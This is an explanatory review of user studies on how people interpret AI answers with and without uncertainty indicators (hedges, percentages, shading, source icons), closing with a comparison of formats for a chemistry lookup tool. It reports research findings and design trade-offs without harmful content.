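When an answer comes without an uncertainty figure, users have to judge it by its content and style. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this. In the study, 301 people in the United States read answers and explanations from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

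The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants' estimates were highest when an answer began with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure". Participants also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

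The researchers then went back to the data they had already collected and looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence. Participants' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't run a new trial with matched wording. The matched wording also didn't help participants choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

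A low probability had little practical use for participants because they had to choose an answer and had no handbook. It warned them that an answer might be wrong but didn't supply the right one. Someone who can decline to answer or look the answer up could benefit more.

### Trials of hedges and scores

In an experiment published in 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw an AI system's answers, and half of those answers were wrong. In two of these groups, some answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

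| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Willingness to rely on the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges brought users' accuracy almost back to that of people without AI. General hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and these could be due to chance. The benefit probably depended on the AI being wrong half the time, because users of a more accurate system gain less from doubting it.

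Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…" and cites this experiment in support. It warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with actual users.

The warning seems justified, because newer results are less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions of the same kind, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

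| Display | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Percentage for the whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Percentages for reasoning steps | 66.9% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy significantly. Shading raised agreement by about 6 percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The diagram reduced checking. The share of answers for which participants clicked on a link fell from 56% to 32%. One participant who saw the diagram explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information.

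The displays may have contained too little information to help readers. The uncertainty figures came from GPT-4o mini, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for which the figures were good. They also balanced the questions by correctness and by level of uncertainty. If wrong answers had high uncertainty no more often than right ones, no reader could have used the figures to tell them apart. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how displays change behaviour than about whether well-calibrated figures would help.

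Good uncertainty figures can also fail to help if people and the AI find the same cases hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice. Participants' decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

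### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

Providers may worry that a chatbot that admits doubt will lose users. Kim and colleagues found some support for this worry. First-person hedges lowered people's willingness to rely on the system by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, but general hedges didn't lower it.

The largest trial of formats found much smaller effects. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it had one of five indicators or none:

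- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with confident or doubtful wording

Percentages received the lowest trust ratings. Labels and source icons received the highest, but scored only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations above percentages. No indicator differed significantly in trust from showing nothing, so the trial offers no good evidence that a percentage drives users away.

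The stated level of confidence had little effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. Across the four formats that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. A reader who took 85% and 30% at face value should have rated them much further apart.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones by 1.9 standard deviations, more than ten times the largest difference between indicators. Trust fell by 0.15 points more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, because people mind following wrong advice more than missing right advice. That is reasonable where mistakes are serious,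 but a chatbot that understates its confidence also leads people to check answers they could have used without checking.

Each participant saw a single screenshot and had nothing at stake. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could learn over months whether its "85%" deserves attention, but a short trial cannot measure that. Records of real conversations cannot easily measure it either because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they show what users write next but not most of their beliefs and later decisions. The paper also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A person can distrust a chatbot in general and still use its answer because they have no other.

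Other evidence is mixed. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which people preferred more certain answers, but also a 2025 study in which medium uncertainty increased trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. The type of explanation made no difference. The certainty an AI expresses therefore affects how sure people feel about their own decisions, which is a problem if that certainty is unfounded.

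### Numbers and words

The main objection to a percentage is that it can make a guess look like a measurement. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages to labels because the percentages seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some read them as the chance that the answer was right. Others read them as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so a reader didn't need to check it again.

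Models may also be worse at expressing doubt in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model had to express its confidence in situations that called for uncertainty. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it chose a number from a scale on which 5 meant certain. This result is for one model, but a developer can't assume that a model asked for a number will express the same doubt it would in words, only more precisely.

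The main argument against words is that people read them differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

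Readers mostly agreed on whether to rely on answers with the strongest and weakest expressions of confidence, but they split almost evenly on "pretty sure" and relied on "pretty confident" much more often. The published shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance. People may also have understood a phrase the same way but required different levels of confidence before relying on it.

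Words have advantages too. Liu and colleagues cite psychological research going back to 1983 in support of expressing uncertainty in natural language. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people on average ranked "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the right order. That may be enough for a reader who only needs to know whether to double-check an answer.

A reader with a threshold needs a number, because nobody can tell whether "fairly sure" is above 90%. Numbers are also easier to check, because a tester can compare them with outcomes but can't do the same for "fairly sure" until somebody defines it. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024) illustrates the step from words to numbers with a room whose temperature is "about 23 degrees". The phrase "give or take a couple of degrees" is still informal, but it puts limits on the uncertainty.

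The risk of false authority is therefore a good reason to withhold a percentage that nobody has checked, but a weak reason to withhold one based on test results. Even a tested percentage should be worded to show what was counted. "In tests, 94 of 100 similar answers were right" is harder to misread than "94% confident", and it doesn't suggest that anyone has checked this particular answer. Adding a decimal place would be misleading if the 94% is uncertain by ±2%. None of these trials tested such wording, so its advantage is plausible but unproven.

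### Formats for an ordinary answer

Suppose a user asks Solvent Helper for the boiling point of toluene, a common solvent. The software could express its uncertainty in at least five ways:

| Format | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "111 °C; in tests, 94 of 100 similar answers were right" | Readers who know what a mistake would cost | Readers may misunderstand what it counts |
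| Verbal scale | "111 °C, very likely right" | Readers who only want to know whether to check | Hard to compare with a threshold |
| Interval | "110 °C to 112 °C, 94%" | Numerical answers, for readers with a tolerance | Doesn't work for names or advice |
| Marks on single claims | "Boils at 111 °C, freezes at −95 °C (check this)" | Long answers | May discourage checking of unmarked claims |
| Declining | "I have no reliable figure; see handbook H" | Costly mistakes, with another source at hand | Withholds right answers too |

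An interval is closest to what the engineer gets. If a chemist's heater can't exceed 115 °C, the chemist can see that the whole interval lies below that limit.

A verbal scale works better if the software defines its terms, for example by using "very likely" only for answers that were right at least 90% of the time in tests. Readers then get a quick impression and can look up the number. The definition helps only those who read it, so printing the number next to the words is safer.

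Marks on single claims show readers which part of a paragraph to check, which a percentage for the whole paragraph can't do. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of long answers, treats locating uncertainty as part of dealing with it, along with evaluating and responding to it. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants found the red shading a useful guide to what needed checking, but opinions of it were divided. The shading came from token probabilities, which also reflect doubt about phrasing, so marks based on checks of whole claims might work better.

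Citations can accompany any of these formats and let a reader check the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research reporting that they can also raise trust when the source only weakly supports the answer. In the trial by Warren and colleagues, source icons received some of the highest trust ratings, even though participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources.

When software declines to answer, the reader can't decide whether to use the answer, so the developer has to choose one threshold for everyone. If Solvent Helper declined whenever its stated confidence was below 90%, it would withhold 30% of its answers, and about two thirds of those would have been right. That suits the chemist with a handbook on the desk, whose threshold is 90%, but the chemist whose handbook is in another building would lose answers worth using. The software could instead ask users how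 serious a mistake would be and set the threshold accordingly, much as a laboratory agrees on a decision rule with its customer.
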